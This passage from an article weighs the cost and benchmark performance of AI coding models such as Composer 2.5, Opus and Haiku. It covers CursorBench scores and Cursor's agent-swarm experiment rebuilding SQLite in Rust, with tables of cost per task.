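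The choice therefore depends more on how much better Opus 4.7 is than on the exact costs. The savings per task are also small compared with wages. The $6.56 difference between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7's default on CursorBench equals about four minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour. If Composer 2.5's code takes five minutes longer to review, the employer spends more than it saves, even when both models solve the task.

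This reasoning applies less to work that nobody waits for or reviews closely, such as running thousands of routine changes against a good set of tests. Tokens are most of the cost of that work, and a failed attempt can be rerun.

### Composer 2.5 as a worker for stronger models

In July, Cursor tested a different way to combine cheap and expensive models. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a swarm of agents in which planners divide a large job into pieces without writing any code, and workers carry out the pieces without doing any planning, so neither has to keep track of the whole job.

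The job was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Cursor gave the agents the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then checked their work against millions of database queries with known answers, without having told them about this test. The new version of the swarm eventually passed the whole test with every combination of models, but the costs differed widely.

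| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Replacing Opus 4.8 with Composer 2.5 as the worker cut the total cost by 74%, to $1,339. The Composer workers cost $411 and the Opus planner cost $928, even though the planner used far fewer tokens.

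The token counts suggest that the gap between the $411 and the $9,373 that GPT-5.5's workers cost is due more to token use than to price, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to price. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, and its workers made up 89% of the bill, which suggests that they used about 13 billion. At Composer 2.5's lowest rate, $411 buys at most 2.1 billion. By that estimate, GPT-5.5's workers used at least six times as many tokens, and each token cost at most about 3.6 times as much.

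The quality of a plan also affects how many tokens it takes to carry out, so the extra tokens don't necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 is an inefficient worker. Composer 2.5 used far more tokens to carry out Fable 5's plans than Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 used fewer tokens for planning than Opus 4.8, but its run cost $895 more in total.

The experiment is good evidence that Composer 2.5 can do most of the work on a big project cheaply when a stronger model plans it. It doesn't show that Composer 2.5 could replace the planner, since Cursor reports no run in which Composer 2.5 did its own planning. The experiment also didn't include Opus 4.7. The project had an 835-page specification, which is more complete than what most software teams have.

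### Cheaper and better models since May

Composer 2.5 was still very good value on CursorBench 3.2 in July. Cursor reports that it scored 56.1% for $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.8 at medium effort got the same score for $2.81, more than six times as much. But other cheap models were getting closer. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 56.8% at high effort for $0.82.

By CursorBench 4.0, with its longer tasks, the advantage had gone. These are some of the results that Cursor lists:

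| Model and effort level | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 27.7% | $0.68 | $2.45 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 30.9% | $0.08 | $0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 42.3% | $0.32 | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 43.7% | $1.17 | $2.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 56.0% | $3.97 | $7.09 |

Opus 5.5 at low effort costs 49 cents more per task than Composer 2.5 and solves 16 more tasks per hundred. Each additional solved task therefore costs about $3, which is less than almost any failure at work costs an employer. The equivalent figure for Opus 4.7 at max effort on version 3.1 is about $650.

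Customers who only want the lowest bill now have better choices than Composer 2.5 too. On version 4.0, eleven configurations scored higher and cost less per task, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Haiku 5.5's score is somewhat uncertain, because Cursor lists it almost 5 points lower on version 4.1, at 37.5% for $0.31 at high effort. Composer 2.5 isn't listed on that version, but 37.5% would still be well above its 27.7%.

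At high effort on version 4.0, Haiku 5.5 solved 42.3% of the tasks at $0.32 per task, while Composer 2.5 solved 27.7% at $0.68. Haiku 5.5 wrote more than four times as many tokens per task (77,057 compared with 17,347) and took more steps (59 compared with 41), but it cost less than half as much because its tokens are much cheaper.
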